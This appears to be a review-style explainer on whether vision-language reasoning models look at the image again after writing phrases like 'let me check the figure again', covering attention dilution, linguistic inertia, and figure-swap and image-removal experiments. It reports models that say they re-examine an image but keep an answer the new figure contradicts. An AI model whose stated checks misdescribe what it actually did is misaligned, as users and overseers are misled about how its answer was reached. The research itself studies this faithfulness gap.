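# Do vision-language reasoning models look at the image again when they reflect?

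## What it means for a model to look at an image again

Vision-language models are language models that take images as well as text and respond in text. They answer questions about charts and photographs, solve geometry problems from a diagram and operate software from screenshots. Many recent ones write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and partway through it they often write a sentence such as "let me check the figure again". Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether the models then look at the image again, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as looking.

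In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced a figure partway through a model's reasoning. In one example, the original figure showed two parallel lines, AB and CD, and a third line, EF, that crossed both. The angle at F was labelled 60°, the line EG cut the angle at E in half, and the question asked for one of the halves. The model subtracted 60° from 180° to get 120°, then halved that to get 60°. The researchers then added a sentence about checking the figure again and swapped in a near-identical figure with the label changed to 50°, which made the correct answer 65°. The model still confirmed 60°. In another example with the same change of label, the model noticed the 50° and corrected its working, so the new label was legible at least some of the time.

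### How an image reaches the model

Current models are fairly similar in design. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba used in many of the experiments, a separate neural network called a vision encoder computes vectors (lists of numbers) for small patches of the picture. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small connecting network then compresses each 2×2 block of these vectors into one vector of the size the language model uses. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. Text also reaches the language model as vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the older Qwen2.5-VL similarly, with patch vectors placed in the input like those of any other token. One image can yield thousands of visual tokens, often far more than the number of text tokens around it.

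The model then works in two stages, which *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the first, prefilling, the model passes the whole input through its stack of layers. At each layer it computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, and it keeps the keys and values in memory. In the second stage, decoding, it writes its response one token at a time. It computes a new query, key and value for each new token and reuses the stored keys and values for all earlier tokens.

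Attention connects a new token to the earlier ones. The model compares the new token's query with the key of each token up to that point, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. The new token's visual attention is the total weight on the visual tokens. If it is 0.05, the visual tokens supply a twentieth of the average and the text supplies the rest. A larger share for text therefore means a smaller one for the image. Every layer contains several attention heads that each do this separately, so a model has no single figure for visual attention, and studies differ in which layers and heads they average over.

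A token can draw only on tokens that come before it. The usual order is the system message, the image, the question and then the model's response, so the question cannot affect the visual tokens. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how the order changes the visual tokens' vectors, working mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared the vector for each image patch with the vector for the same patch when the model saw the image alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, and they attributed the remaining difference to the system message. With the question before the image, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the patches that changed most. The model's reasoning comes after the image in either order, so it cannot change these vectors.

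Some designs are more complicated. Qwen3-VL, for example, takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This makes the stored vectors richer, but it still happens in the same pass, before the model writes the first word of its reasoning.

"Looking again" in such a model therefore means only that a token written late in the response has a new query. That query may put weight on patches to which earlier tokens gave little, and so bring out a detail that the response has not yet used, but the vectors it retrieves were computed before the reasoning began. *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about stored values, using the example of a model that has been inspecting a tower and now needs to read the writing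 on a black dish below it. If the surrounding software crops that region, magnifies it and encodes it as a further image, the new visual tokens come after the reasoning and can depend on the search for writing. Models such as DeepEyes and Mini-o3 request crops of this kind. Unless the image or part of it is supplied again, a model has only the first encoding to go back to.

In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against this design, which they call "passive, one-off" encoding, and conclude that the models in effect reason in text alone. They are right that details lost in the encoding stay lost however long the model reasons. On their test of tasks that are easy to see and hard to put into words, asking for step-by-step reasoning often helped little. But their conclusion goes too far as a description of the mechanism, because the visual tokens remain in the context and every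 generated token can attend to them. Lost detail does not account for the angle either. When Shi and colleagues gave each of 15 models the original and the replacement figures separately, with no earlier reasoning in the context, average accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 percentage points. The models could therefore use the replacement figures well enough when given them alone.

### Where the sentences about checking come from

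A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Developers now often release a model, such as Qwen3-VL, in two versions. The thinking model is trained to write long traces, and the instruct model follows instructions without them. These pairs are useful for experiments because the two versions share an architecture and differ mainly in the last part of their training.

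A reflective statement is a sentence in the model's own response that says it is checking or reconsidering something. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, separate visual reflection, which concerns what the picture shows ("Let me double-check the image"), from verbal reflection, which concerns the argument ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong"). Counts of reflective statements can mix the two. Shi and colleagues found reflective triggers in 93% and 97% of the responses of two Qwen3-VL thinking models, but those triggers include words like "wait", which may introduce a check of the algebra rather than the image. The instruct versions reached 87% and 91% with a system prompt that asked for reflection. A reflective statement also differs from a user re-examination request, in which the user tells the model to look again in a new turn.

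The habit became prominent with text-only models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model produced 16 responses to each problem, and simple rules scored them for a correct final answer and the required format. Training then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It did not prescribe or reward particular intermediate steps. The model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and at one point in training they suddenly used the word "wait" much more often, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

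A reward of this kind can make "let me check" more common because the phrase appears in responses that end correctly, whether or not the model checked anything. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from. It already wrote "wait" and proposed to verify its work before reinforcement learning. Reflection was more frequent afterward, but responses that contained it were not necessarily more accurate.

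Vision-language models learned to reflect in two ways. One was the same kind of reinforcement learning, applied to problems with images. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reported an aha moment in the small Qwen2-VL-2B. It compared four such attempts, including its own, and found that only two had produced one.

The other route was imitation, where it is easiest to see that a model can write about looking at an image without looking at it. For *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a training set by having GPT-4o describe each image and DeepSeek-R1, which cannot take images, write the reasoning from the description. A third model then removed phrases such as references to "the caption", so that the reasoning read as if it had been written with the image in view. A vision-language model trained on such traces learns to imitate visual reasoning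 from a model that had no access to the images. Chen and colleagues call the reflective phrases in these traces "pseudo aha moments". They report that training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 55,000 examples containing them lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 31.8 to 21.3, but that training it on 25,000 examples chosen to exclude them lowered the score almost as much, to 21.6. The imitation therefore seems to have lowered the score whether or not the examples contained those phrases.

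Current thinking models combine these training methods. After its initial training phase, Qwen3-VL was trained with long reasoning examples, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell from a sentence the model writes which method produced it.

### Attention, dependence and accuracy

Studies that ask whether a model "really looks again" often run together three different questions. Does visual attention rise after the reflective statement? Does the answer come to depend on the image again, in the sense that a different image at that point would have led to a different answer? And does accuracy improve? The angle problem is enough to pull them apart. Suppose that the figure shows 50° throughout, that the correct answer is 65°, and that the model has so far arrived at 60°. After writing that it will check, it might go on in any of these ways:

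| What the model does after the statement | Attention rises | Answer depends on the image again | Accuracy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts more weight on the figure, but repeats the 60° already in its text | yes | no | no |
| Puts more weight on the figure, misreads the label as 56° and answers 62° | yes | yes | no |
| Moves the same total weight from blank background to the label, reads 50° and answers 65° | no | yes | yes |
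| Had read 50° correctly but subtracted wrongly; redoes the subtraction and answers 65° | no | no | yes |

Accuracy scores don't reveal the case in the last row, where the model improves its answer by rereading its own text and would not have detected a new image at that moment.

Measurements of real models disagree in similar ways. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, Shi and colleagues found that visual attention in one of the middle layers roughly doubled over the hundred tokens after an inserted reflective statement. But when the figure was swapped at that point, the model gave the right answer for the new figure in only 36.6% of cases, compared with about 76% when given such figures from the start.

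More attention to the image can accompany worse answers. Abhinandan and colleagues compared prompts with the question before and after the image, on yes/no questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got right only with the question last. Attention from the answer to the image peaked at 0.237 with the question first, when the model was wrong, and at 0.094 with the question last. When they blocked all of that attention on a separate set of 250 questions, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points with the question first and did not change with the question last. The answer could still depend on the image in the second case, because a question that follows the image can attend to it, and the question's tokens probably pass on what the answer needs. These were short answers without a reasoning trace, but in long answers too, a token that pays little direct attention to the image may still depend heavily on it through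 the text in between.

The total attention on an image also doesn't indicate which parts of the image receive it. Gao, Fan and colleagues show a document page on which patches in the blank top margin receive high attention. Training can change when a model attends to the image. *Reflect to Inform* (2026) reports that visual attention fades steadily along the trace in its base model but spikes inside the reflective passage after special training. The paper warns that a model that merely copies the form of such passages may still not use the image.

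Reflective wording is no better as a sign that a model's answer depends on the image. When Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of images with mosaics, reasoning models wrote more reflective statements about both the image and their reasoning. They still showed little ability to decline to answer, though a second look at a covered label should have led them to do so.

Testing for dependence means changing something and seeing whether the answer changes, as the image swap test behind the angle example does. That requires inserting text into the model's own response, and measuring attention requires access to its internal weights. Commercial interfaces generally allow neither, so most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Shi and colleagues could test Google's Gemini 3 Flash only by asking it in a user message to re-examine the image, so they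 learned nothing about the effect of the model's own reflective statements.

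## Why attention to the image may fall as the text grows

Writing several thousand words of reasoning makes a model's context much longer, while the number of visual tokens stays the same. Several papers give this as the reason that models attend less to the image. The drop in attention is not mathematically necessary, though some of these papers present it as nearly so.

### The dilution argument

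Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* that attention to the image tends to fall because attention weights add up to one. The average weight in a context of n tokens is therefore 1/n, which shrinks with every token the model writes. Since the number of visual tokens is constant, their combined share tends to shrink too, and it approaches zero if the text goes on long enough.

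A model might start with 1,000 visual tokens from an image and 100 text tokens from the prompt. If every token gets the same score (the match between its key and the new token's query), every token gets the same weight, so the image gets 1,000 out of 1,100 parts of the attention, or 91%. After 4,000 tokens of reasoning, its share falls to 1,000 out of 5,100, or 20%. If the software then copies the visual tokens into the context a second time, the share rises to 2,000 out of 6,100, or 33%.

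But attention exists to give some tokens higher scores than others. A token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose that each visual token scores higher than each text token by an amount d. Each visual token then counts for as much as exp(d) text tokens, and after 4,000 tokens of reasoning the image's share is

1000·exp(d) / (1000·exp(d) + 4100)

When d is zero, this gives the 20% above. When d is about 1.4, a visual token counts for roughly four text tokens and the image is back to half of the attention. Keeping the original 91% would take a d of about 3.7. A longer text lowers the image's share if d stays constant, but the increase in d needed to offset this grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, by about 0.7 per doubling. Length alone therefore does not force a model to neglect the image. Ma and colleagues allow for this in passing when they write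 that the share shrinks "unless the model becomes increasingly peaked" on the image.

The image's total share of attention matters even less when the model checks a single detail. Suppose the 60° label in the angle problem occupies four visual tokens. If all tokens had equal scores, those four would get 0.4% of the attention before the model wrote anything. To put half of its weight on the label, an attention head has to score those tokens about 5.6 above everything else at the start, and about 7.2 above after 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of that gap is needed from the start, and the long trace adds about 1.5 to it.

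The advantage can also be negative. Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, measured attention in LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, as it described photographs. Its input held 576 visual tokens and 21 instruction tokens, so equal scores would have put nearly all of the initial attention on the image. The visual tokens received much less than that. Some of the attention went to the token that marks the start of the sequence, which has almost no meaning but receives a great deal of attention in the deeper layers. Low attention to the image late in a response therefore doesn't show dilution by itself, because it may have been low from the start.

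Their remedy acts on d directly. Before the model converts scores into weights, the method raises each visual token's score by a fraction of its size (one half for LLaVA). It also penalizes words the model would have predicted without the image. Together, these changes reduced hallucinations (statements that contradict the image) without shortening the text or adding visual tokens.

### The theorems in *Qwen Look Again*

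Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to prove the dilution argument in *Qwen Look Again*. One of their theorems states that visual attention decreases as the response grows. The other states that reinserting visual tokens increases it. They use the second theorem to justify a method that reinserts the image during reflection.

The proofs concern mutual information, which here means the amount by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the response. If x is the text prompt, c the image, y the response and H the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, then

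I(y; c | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c)

Chu and colleagues assume that every token in the context contributes about the same amount of information. From this they infer that the mutual information is at most roughly r·H(y | x, c), where r is the fraction of tokens that are visual. As the response grows, r falls, and they conclude that the model's attention to the image also falls.

This argument depends mainly on the assumption of equal information, which is the equal-score case again, and a trained model can depart from it in the same way. The bound is also false in general. Suppose that a model always answers a yes/no question about an image correctly, and that the answer is "yes" for half of the images. The image determines the answer, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But H(y | x, c), the supposed upper limit, is zero, because no uncertainty about the answer remains once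 the image is known.

Even a valid upper bound can fall without the quantity it bounds falling. This bound need not fall, because H(y | x, c) is a sum over the generated tokens and normally grows with the response. If each generated token adds the same entropy, the bound in the worked example is about nine times as high after 4,000 tokens as after 100, although r has dropped from 83% to 20%. The mutual information itself cannot fall as the response grows, because it is a sum of one term per generated token, as shown in the paper's appendix, and each term is a mutual information, which is never negative. The amount that each new token adds can fall, and this is probably what Chu and colleagues mean. That is a reasonable conjecture, but it doesn't follow from their argument. Neither the total mutual information nor the amount added per token is the same as attention.

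The theorem about inserting visual tokens also has a smaller problem. Inserting k visual tokens into a context of L tokens, L_c of them visual, raises the visual share to (L_c + k)/(L + k), as long as the context contains any text. The appendix proves this correctly, but the main text of the paper's second version gives a ratio that works out to (L_c + k)/(L + 2k), which counts the added tokens twice in the denominator. That ratio is lower than the original share whenever visual tokens make up more than half of the context. With 1,000 visual tokens and 100 text tokens, copying the whole image raises its share from 91% to 95%, but the ratio in the main text gives 65%.

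This slip doesn't affect the proof that the share of visual tokens rises. The claim that visual information rises too is harder to accept, since an exact copy of the visual tokens contains nothing about the picture that the originals lacked. Copying may still help in practice because the copies, unlike the originals, can incorporate information from the reasoning, but experiments would need to test this.

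### When a model no longer needs the image

A model may also attend less to the image because it has already written down what it needs. Once the response states that the angle at F is 60°, later steps can take the number from the text. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this idea mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They blocked attention from the answer to the visual tokens, kept everything the model had already computed, and measured how much accuracy fell.

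One task was to count the objects of a given colour in a scene of six or seven objects, with up to 120 words of reasoning. Blocking attention to the image from the start of the response reduced accuracy. Blocking it only after 32 tokens reduced accuracy by about two-thirds as much, and blocking it after 64 tokens had little effect. The researchers then added text descriptions of the scene. When the description listed every object with its colour, blocking the image made no difference to overall accuracy. When the description left out the colours, or was replaced with unrelated text of the same length, blocking reduced accuracy at least as much as it had without any description.

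If longer text by itself made a model stop using the image, the unrelated text should have had some of the same effect. These additions were much shorter than the traces of thinking models, so length could still have an effect in longer text. But the result shows that a fall in attention can be harmless if the text contains the information needed to answer the current question. Osaka and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly places the only yellow star in the lower left quadrant. That answer does not help if the next question is how many green objects are in the quadrant, because it did not state the colours of the objects there.

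The text also has to be right, and models tend to make mistakes when they read the image. Jin and colleagues turned the visual and the purely textual steps of mathematics and logic problems into separate test questions, and models did about 20% worse on the visual ones. A second look would be most useful when the model has misread something and written the mistake down, but a model that now works from its own text has no opportunity to discover it.

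### Linguistic inertia

Linguistic inertia is the tendency to continue in line with text already written even when other input contradicts it. Researchers use several names for it and don't all mean quite the same thing by them.

Liu and colleagues, writing about LLaVA in 2024, used the term "text inertia" for a model's tendency to repeat a hallucination even after the image is removed. They took descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph, removed the photograph, and kept only the text before the object's name. In all three models they tested, the same object was named again in a substantial proportion of cases. The preceding text was therefore enough to produce the error, but the test doesn't show that the model would have kept to it against clear visual evidence. *Conscious Gaze* (2025) uses the same term for a model that adds a dog to a picnic scene while its visual attention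 collapses partway through the description. In that example, the inertia comes at least partly from an association between dogs and picnics that the model learned in training.

Papers on reasoning models mostly use the idea in a narrower sense. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), "textual inertia" means that a model sticks to an error in its reasoning and neglects the visual evidence against it. Shi and colleagues use "reasoning inertia" for a model that keeps reasoning about the first figure after they have replaced it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses "answer inertia" for an early commitment to an answer, right or wrong, that later steps reinforce and seldom revise. It doesn't require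 any conflict with an image. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does use the term "linguistic inertia", for models whose visual attention fails to recover when they write "Let me check".

The term also applies where there is no image. In *Why Thinking Hurts?* (2026), Zhang, Yin and colleagues studied OpenOneRec, a language model that recommends items based on a user's past choices. It represents each item as a three-part code, from coarse to fine, and recommends an item by generating its code. It can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language first. In the smaller version, with 1.7 billion parameters, this reasoning made the recommendations worse. The proportion of relevant items that appeared in its top five suggestions (recall) fell from 1.78% to 1.14% for advertisements and from 1.95% to 1.45% for products.

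Attention to the user's item history also fell, by 15.5% for advertisements and 9.6% for products, and it recovered when the reasoning was only 32 tokens long. Dilution would produce both results, but an earlier version of the paper, which still called the effect "textual inertia", also compared attention per token. The average ordinary text token received 27 times as much attention as the average item-code token without reasoning, and 41 times as much with it. If only the amount of text had changed, and not the relative scores of text and item codes, that ratio would have stayed the same.

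Zhang and colleagues then looked at the logits, the scores the model gives to possible outputs before converting them to probabilities. For products, the change in the logits when the model reasoned correlated at r = 0.680 with the difference between the text-only and history-only logits. They take this to mean that reasoning pulls the model toward what it would have recommended from the text without the history. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities are differences from the same history-only logits. They would be correlated even if the three sets of logits were unrelated, with r = 0.5 if the variances were equal.

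On advertisements, reasoning worsened the rank of the coarse part of the correct item code in 59% of cases and of the finest part in 69%. The text apparently preserves a general idea of what the user likes but not the detail needed to pick out one item, much as a description of a diagram might preserve its shape and lose a label. However, in the earlier version of the paper, reasoning raised the larger model's recall for advertisements from 2.34% to 2.75%. Still, if generated text can draw a model away from a list of past purchases, the vision encoder is probably not the only reason it can draw a model away from an image.

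### Four explanations and what would tell them apart

A model that writes "let me check the figure again" might still not go back to using the image, for at least four reasons. Each reason suggests different remedies.

| Explanation | What should restore the use of the image | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution by length | A shorter trace, or more visual tokens | Whether the earlier text is true |
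| Over-trust of the model's own text | Deleting or correcting the false claim | Removing unrelated text |
| A phrase learned as style | Training in which the phrase accompanies a real use of the image | Inserting the phrase instead of a neutral sentence |
| Dependence on who asks | Putting the request in a new user turn | Putting the same words in the model's own response |

Dilution is the simplest of these explanations, and the only one that implies 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text would be as harmful as 4,000 tokens of mistaken reasoning. It also implies a gradual decline, so it can't explain why a model would ignore the image after a single false sentence.

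Over-trust depends on the content of the text. One sentence giving the angle as 60° could be enough to override the label, and repeating it might strengthen the effect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small experiment that makes this plausible. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reasoned about and answered 200 problems from MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. Over several further turns, it was told to reason more and answer again, with all its earlier work still in the context. After one round it was almost certain of its answers, but no more accurate. The experiment measured confidence, not use of the image, so it cannot show that the model would have ignored a contradictory figure.

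Models learn to write the phrase by imitation or from rewards for correct final answers, so it may be only a matter of style. There is some evidence that whole reasoning steps can contribute nothing to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer through the traces of several families of reasoning models. The probability often jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and then stayed there. Stopping at that point shortened the traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. However, the later steps are not necessarily reflective statements, and a check that confirms a correct answer would also leave its probability unchanged.

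Who asks the model to look again could matter, because instruction training teaches a model to act on what users say, while a sentence in its own response only has to lead to a plausible next sentence. To test this, Shi and colleagues kept the image and the earlier reasoning the same and moved the request from the model's response to a user turn. This hardly changes the length of the context, so dilution cannot explain a large difference between the two placements. A user who asks for another look may also seem to doubt the answer, and a model might change it just to comply. Replacing the image helps rule this out, because a model that changed its answer without looking would seldom give the one that fits the new image.

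The explanations can also all be true at once, and some experiments cannot separate them. A longer trace usually repeats its conclusions more often, so a failure that grows with length could come from dilution or from over-trust. Supplying the image again raises its share of the tokens, but it also interrupts the text and puts the image next to the words that follow. To separate length from content, an experiment has to change one and hold the other constant, as Osaka and colleagues did with their unrelated descriptions.

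## Attention and reflective statements measured during long reasoning

Studies since 2025 largely agree that models' attention to the image usually falls as they reason, although longer text does not make this inevitable. The studies agree much less on what happens when a model writes that it will look again, and on whether the fall in attention explains the models' mistakes.

### How researchers measure visual attention

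Plotting visual attention as a single curve requires choosing what to average. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) sum the attention weights from a generated token to all the visual tokens, then average this sum over all layers. Chu and colleagues also average over all layers, but they report the mean weight per visual token. As long as the number of visual tokens stays the same, the two measures give curves that differ only in scale.

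The choice of layers matters more. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) first checked which layers attend to the relevant part of an image. They took 100 images with a box around the evidence and measured how well each layer's attention weights separated the visual tokens inside the box from those outside, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 2B and 8B thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, the first six layers scored best, at about 0.75 to 0.77. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, an open-weight model with a different design, layers 15 to 20 scored best. Averaging over all layers mixes these with layers whose attention is a poor guide to where the evidence is, which can hide a real change in the useful layers.

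Visual attention is also measured as a share, so it depends on which other tokens the researchers count. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) leaves out the tokens before the image, which often attract a lot of attention whatever the question is, and reports each layer separately. If a study includes those tokens, extra attention to the first token in the sequence looks the same as a loss of attention to the image.

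### The decline along the trace

*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) was an early report of the decline, in QVQ-72B-Preview, a large reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. One-eighth of the way through its reasoning, the model still attended well to the image. After that, its visual attention rose and fell in individual layers but declined overall. In several cases examined token by token in layer 16, attention to the image had largely faded about a fifth of the way through the response.

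Other models behave similarly. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, measured how Qwen2.5-VL-7B divided its attention among the image, the question and the text generated so far. On four benchmarks that depend heavily on the image, visual attention rose briefly at the start and then fell. Jin and colleagues found that a growing share of attention went to reasoning tokens in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that visual attention declined in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-VL, more steeply on mathematics problems than when finding differences between images. In the older LLaVA-1.5, visual attention had little room to fall because it was already close to zero in almost every layer.

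Raghu and Pandev made the most systematic measurements. They ran three models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, and two annotators drew boxes around everything in the image that a correct answer required. They compared attention at seven points, from the first token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer. For every model on every benchmark, visual attention was lower at the end than at the start in at least 94% of responses. Attention to the boxed regions also fell, on average by between just over 50% and 91%. All three models are small (the two Qwen models have 8 billion parameters or fewer), and the researchers note that larger ones might behave differently.

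Training for reasoning may itself lower visual attention. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared a reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart and found that the reasoning model put less weight on the image and more on the user's instructions. They then computed the average difference between the model's internal vectors in long and short reasoning traces, and added a multiple of that difference during generation to make the reasoning longer, a method called "steering". Attention to the image fell further, and attention to the instructions rose again.

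Dilution can't easily explain this rise, since extra text should lower the share of attention on both the instructions and the image. The model must be giving the instructions higher attention scores relative to the image. The steering could have caused some of this, since it changes the internal vectors the model uses to compute those scores.

### Whether the decline goes with wrong answers

Wang and colleagues measured the ratio of the visual attention that responses accumulated late in the reasoning to the attention they accumulated early. It averaged 0.680 for correct responses and 0.532 for incorrect ones, so attention fell in both groups, but less when the answer was right. This doesn't establish that the fall caused the errors. Harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, and longer reasoning would lower the ratio even if it didn't cause errors.

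Raghu and Pandev found that the connection between visual attention and correctness depends on the task. On HallusionBench, which includes images altered to mislead models, incorrect responses had lower visual attention than correct ones throughout. On MathVista, incorrect responses started with more visual attention than correct ones and then dropped below them, so total attention over the reasoning was about the same for both. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science questions, low visual attention was associated with errors mainly when the model was also confident. That combination predicted errors in GLM-4.6V-Flash and the 8B Qwen model, but it did not predict errors on MathVista.

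They also tried to use visual attention to catch errors. Their basic filter accepted the 90% of answers in which the model was most certain of its words. A modified filter replaced the accepted answers that had the least visual attention with others. With GLM-4.6V-Flash, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro and raised it by 1.9 points on MathVista. Overall, the modified filter helped in 6 of 18 comparisons and hurt in 12. The likely reason is that in a mathematics problem, the model often needs the figure only until it has read off the quantities. A model that keeps going back to the figure after that may be having trouble with it.

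The fall in attention to the boxed regions does not rule out a harmless explanation, although the paper argues that it does. A model that has already written down the number in the box has less need to attend to the box. Raghu and Pandev's appendix also reports that as both Qwen models attended less to the image, the boxed regions received a growing share of the remaining visual attention.

*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) gives nearly the opposite account. It reports that prompts such as "think step by step" scatter attention over irrelevant parts of the image, and that correct answers are associated with more attention to the relevant parts in all the models tested. Both results can be right, since one compares reasoning with direct answering and the other compares the start of a reasoning trace with its end. If scattering is the main problem, raising total attention to the image would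 not solve it.

Tian and colleagues interrupted three open reasoning models of about 7 billion parameters (R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1) during their reasoning, at commas, full stops and line breaks, and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose with more reasoning and then levelled off. On HallusionBench and on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered without the image, it dropped by more than 2% from its peak. GPT-5 classified 55% of Vision-R1's errors after full reasoning as perception errors, such as misread charts, and 33% as logic errors. For about a third of the perception errors, the model had answered correctly at an earlier interruption.

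Tian and colleagues conclude that the models perceive images less accurately as their reasoning gets longer. The one-third figure is weak support for this, as they partly acknowledge, because it counts a question if any of several early answers was right. A yes/no question will therefore nearly always be counted if the model wavers between the two answers. Longer reasoning also isn't generally harmful. Liu and colleagues found that on most tasks, accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, and the best length was greater for mathematics than for questions about what an image shows. Removing the content of the reasoning while keeping its format lowered performance on both kinds of task. Jin and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers across many models and found that it raised accuracy by an average of 6.1% in mathematics and lowered it by 4.8% in counting objects.

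Another test by Tian and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether the model is still using the image. They had GPT-5 write true and false claims about each image without seeing the question, such as "The letter A is at the top vertex of the triangle". They inserted these claims at different points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning and had it judge each one with a yes or no. Its accuracy fell as the reasoning went on and eventually approached 0.5, the level of guessing. A model they trained with a reward for such judgements stayed near 0.9 throughout.

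This is better evidence of a real loss than an attention curve, because the model's own text seldom contained the answer. But it is surprising that a model would be unable to find a letter in a triangle after a few hundred words about something else. The claims appeared in the middle of a trace and the system prompt did not explain them, so the untrained model may sometimes not have treated them as questions about the image.

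### Removing the image partway through

Sun and colleagues tested how much the reasoning depends on the image by removing the image partway through. They divided each of QVQ-72B-Preview's traces into eight equal parts, kept the text up to one of the boundaries, and had the model finish the reasoning without the image. They first cleared the stored keys and values and had the model process its earlier text again, so the rest of the reasoning could draw only on the image information written in that text.

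The test used MathVista questions, excluding the 30.9% that the model could answer correctly from the text alone. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% with the image removed halfway. Removing it early could lower accuracy by about 20 points, which is expected because the test kept only questions the model had failed without the image.

The model's dependence on the image is small by the midpoint, but it fades more slowly than Sun and colleagues' formula implies. They describe the loss as proportional to e^(−k), where k is the number of eighths completed before removal. By that formula, a loss of 2.2 points at k = 4 would imply a loss of about 44 points at k = 1, which is more than the model's entire score.

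They interpret the small loss from removing the image at the midpoint as over-reliance on text. It could equally well be that the model has usually written down what it needs by then, as in the counting task of Osaka and colleagues. The two explanations differ in cases where the model wrote down something wrong. An ideal reasoner would use the second half to check its readings against the figure, and would lose those corrections without it. QVQ-72B-Preview lost a net 2.2 points, or about one in twenty of its correct answers. So if it did look at the image again in the second half, this did not correct many mistakes, even though the model writes a good deal about checking the image.

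However, accuracy is only a rough measure of how much a model depends on the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven models on three common benchmarks and found that accuracy fell nearly to chance without an image, but fell much less than expected when the image was heavily blurred or completely black. A model can therefore score well above chance on some tests with almost no visual information. Sun and colleagues largely avoided this problem by excluding questions that the model could answer from the text alone, but lucky guesses still count as correct, with or without the image.

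### Attention after a reflective statement

Reflection did not reverse the decline in visual attention when Chu and colleagues tested it with 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They used prompts such as "Look at the image again" to make the model write a passage of reflection, but did not give it the image again. Its visual attention kept falling as the text grew.

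Reflection did not reduce hallucinations either. Chu and colleagues measured the proportion of objects mentioned in the text that were absent from the photograph. In LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model, this proportion rose as the text got longer, and reflection made no difference. Some of the rise is probably unrelated to attention, since descriptions tend to name obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later. But a model that checked the photograph should have removed some of the errors. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write reflections in text alone. The proportion of hallucinated objects in its final answers was 8.7%, compared with 9.4% for the original model.

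Tian and colleagues report that visual attention rose sharply and immediately after each of two kinds of insertion. For the first, which they call a focus prompt, they inserted one of three sentences into the model's own response at four roughly even intervals: "I need to see the image", "I have to look back" or "Let me verify against the visual input". Models write the same kind of reflective statements themselves. For the second, visual replay, they inserted a lower-resolution copy of the image at similar points, in a new user turn.

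Measured visual attention rises after visual replay partly because the measure sums attention to all earlier visual tokens, and the replayed copy adds more of them. Added tokens don't explain the rise after the focus prompt, and that rise contradicts Chu and colleagues.

| | Chu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 500 photographs | One problem from MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions with diagrams |
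| Model | Not named for the attention curves | Vision-R1 |
| What prompted the second look | Prompts such as "Look at the image again", followed by a written reflection | A short sentence inserted four times in the model's response |
| Layers | Average over all | Average over all |
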